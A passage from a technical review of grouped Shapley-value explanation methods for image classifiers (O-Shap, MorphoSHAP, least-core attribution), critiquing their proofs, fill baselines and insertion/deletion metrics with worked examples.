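In their test on ResNet50, Rashid and colleagues filled the hidden regions with uniform grey. They didn't compare it with other fills.

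### Regions that the classifier scores alike

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses the classifier itself to form the groups. O-Shap first traces edges to divide the image into small regions, then merges adjacent regions with similar scores. A region's score is the classifier's output when only that region is visible and the rest of the image is replaced with the mean value. The paper calls the result a semantic segmentation, but the semantic information comes only from the classifier's scores, since no separate network recognises objects.

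Zhou, Xiao and Weng give a proof that their merging rule produces a consistent hierarchy, in which a classifier that recognises a dog in a small region also recognises one in every larger region around it. The proof assumes that a merged region's score is about the average of its parts' scores, which needn't be true of a network. For example, with a black baseline, the two-patch classifier $x_1 x_2$ gives each patch alone a score of 0 and the two together a score of 1.

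Their argument for using groups also contains an error. They claim that a region can matter even though none of its pixels ever changes the output, so that the null-player axiom wrongly gives every pixel zero. But if no pixel ever changed the output, adding the region's pixels one by one would never change it either, so the region couldn't matter. The difficulty with single pixels is instead that a region's credit is spread thinly over many of them.

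On ImageNet photographs with known object outlines, O-Shap's heatmaps had an average overlap of 0.338 with the object, compared with 0.278 for ordinary SHAP and 0.225 for h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. SHAP was better at matching the box drawn around the object, scoring 0.615 to O-Shap's 0.471. Neither measure tests whether the heatmaps show what the classifier uses. The results also don't show whether the new merging rule helped, because the paper compares it with rectangles and standard superpixels only in example pictures.

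O-Shap uses the mean value as its fill, and the paper reports no tests of other fills. The fill has more influence here than in ShapBPT because it affects the groups as well as the credit they receive. O-Shap decides each merge using scores computed on images that are nearly all fill.

### Nested shapes as players

MorphoSHAP uses shapes of different sizes as the players. For each brightness level, it finds the connected areas darker than that level and the connected areas at least that bright, then fills their holes. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, like an eye within a head. The method drops shapes that mostly overlap with ones it has already kept, then uses KernelSHAP to estimate the Shapley values of the rest from 1,024 coalitions.

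Each shape also gets a label for its size and geometry, such as "large elongated structure". These labels let readers compare explanations across images, which they can't do with individual pixels. In half of the satellite images of rivers, for example, the shape with the most credit was elongated.

Because shapes can be nested, removing one from a coalition doesn't always hide its pixels. A pixel stays visible as long as any shape that contains it is present, so removing the eye changes nothing while the head is present. Pixels outside all the shapes stay visible in every coalition, so if the water behind an egret isn't in any shape, it gets no credit, even when the classifier depends on it.

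Prabhakaran and colleagues report that MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four of the five datasets and the best deletion score on three. On ImageNet, it scored 0.876 for insertion and 0.126 for deletion, compared with 0.792 and 0.175 for ShapBPT. The scores aren't directly comparable, because MorphoSHAP's curves add or remove one whole shape per step. Suppose the first of ten shapes covers 40% of the image, and restoring all of it raises the output from 0 to 0.9. The area under the curve is about 0.82 with one step per shape, but only about 0.54 if an ordinary curve restores the same pixels first, one at a time.

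Of the three grouping methods, only MorphoSHAP comes with a comparison of fills. Prabhakaran and colleagues used mid-grey as standard and tried five alternatives on ImageNet and EuroSAT images. They also changed the size classes that the method uses to pick out shapes:

| Fill and size classes | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image mean, standard classes | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey, standard classes | 0.875 | 0.244 |
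| Noise, standard classes | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White, standard classes | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur, standard classes | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black, standard classes | 0.786 | 0.337 |
| Mid-grey, four equal classes | 0.737 | 0.455 |
| Mid-grey, eight logarithmic classes | 0.898 | 0.194 |

They conclude that the method is highly robust to the fill, except that it performs clearly worse with black. However, the curves use the same fill as the Shapley calculation, and the paper doesn't compare the heatmaps themselves, so the experiment has the same weakness as the one on object detectors. The last two rows show that changing the size classes moved both scores more than changing the fill did, although part of that difference may come from the number of steps in the curve.

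### Replacing the Shapley rule with the least core

All these methods still average a player's contribution over many contexts. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) object to this averaging. They are concerned with "contextual distractors", which are regions that raise the score when little else is visible but lower it in the complete picture.

They propose the least core, another rule from game theory. It compares the credit that each coalition's members receive in total, $x(S)$, with the output $v(S)$ that the coalition produces alone. It then divides the credit so that the largest shortfall is as small as possible:

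$$\min_{x,\ \varepsilon \ge 0} \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(N) = v(N), \quad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S.$$

As an example, take a picture of a cat with a red marker in the corner. The players are the head, the body and the marker, and the cat scores are:

| Visible | Without marker | With marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing else | 0 | 2 |
| head | 3 | 5 |
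| body | 3 | 5 |
| head and body | 8 | 7 |

The marker adds 2 if it arrives first or second and −1 if it arrives last, so its Shapley value is 1. Under the least core, the head and body together must get at least $8 - \varepsilon$ and the marker at least $2 - \varepsilon$. The total is 7, so $\varepsilon$ can't be below 1.5, and at that value the marker gets 0.5 and the head and body share 6.5. The head can get anything from 3 to 3.5, and the body gets the rest. The least core often allows a range of allocations like this, so the user needs a further rule to choose one. In their test on natural images, Nagarajan and colleagues choose the allocation with the smallest sum of squares.

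Both rules give the marker positive credit here, although removing it would raise the score from 7 to 8. The least core gives it less credit. To measure the marker's effect on the complete picture, a user can compare the outputs with and without the marker.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much more credit the Shapley value gives a distractor, but the bound is less useful than it seems. For the same reason as in the example, $\varepsilon$ is at least half the difference between the distractor's effect on an empty picture and its effect on a complete one. If the effect falls evenly as patches appear, the Shapley value is exactly midway between those two effects, and the bound does not guarantee any difference. The marker above shows a difference because its effect stays at 2 and then drops suddenly.

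The rule was tested on networks trained to distinguish dogs, cats and birds in pictures where every dog and 30% of the cats had a red marker. The test used only cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. On ResNet-50, the Shapley value gave each marker patch 0.220 on average, and the least core gave 0.041. On a vision transformer, the averages were 0.419 for the Shapley value and −0.221 for the least core.

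Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for natural distractors in ImageNet photographs. In a picture of a flagpole, adding the flag to a large part of the scene lowered the flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's Shapley value was 3.76, and its least-core attribution was 1.77. Across 354 such regions for ResNet-50, the average Shapley value was 2.34 and the average least-core attribution was 1.26. For randomly placed control regions, the least-core attribution was higher than the Shapley value, at 0.84 versus 0.61, so the least core doesn't lower all attributions. They acknowledge that they selected the distractors for their change of sign, and that the results don't describe ImageNet images in general.

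The calculation also omits a key constraint used in the proof, which comes from the coalition that contains everything except the distractor. The experiments sample coalitions by including each patch with a probability of one half, then add the empty and the full image. With 49 or 64 patches, such a sample will almost never contain the coalition used in the proof, although adding it would take only one more evaluation.

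Changing the weights in the average can have a similar effect without the least core. When Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as one player and gave more weight to nearly complete pictures, the marker's credit on ResNet-50 fell from 0.457 above the least-core value to 0.145 below it. They filled the hidden parts of the photographs with ImageNet's mean colour and didn't test whether the least core makes heatmaps more stable when the fill changes.

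### Distant regions and missing groups

ShapBPT and O-Shap merge only adjacent regions, so they can't account for correlation between an object and its usual background. An egret and the water around it may be adjacent, but if the method merges them, the map no longer shows which one the classifier uses. If they stay separate, the user still has to choose between marginal and conditional values.

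A missing group also has to be replaced with a baseline, and grouping doesn't remove the effect of a bad one. If the fifteen irrelevant patches in the earlier brain scan become one player, that player gets 0.60, the same total credit the patches had separately. None of these four papers tests whether grouping makes heatmaps less sensitive to the baseline, which would require computing heatmaps for the same groups with several baselines and comparing them.
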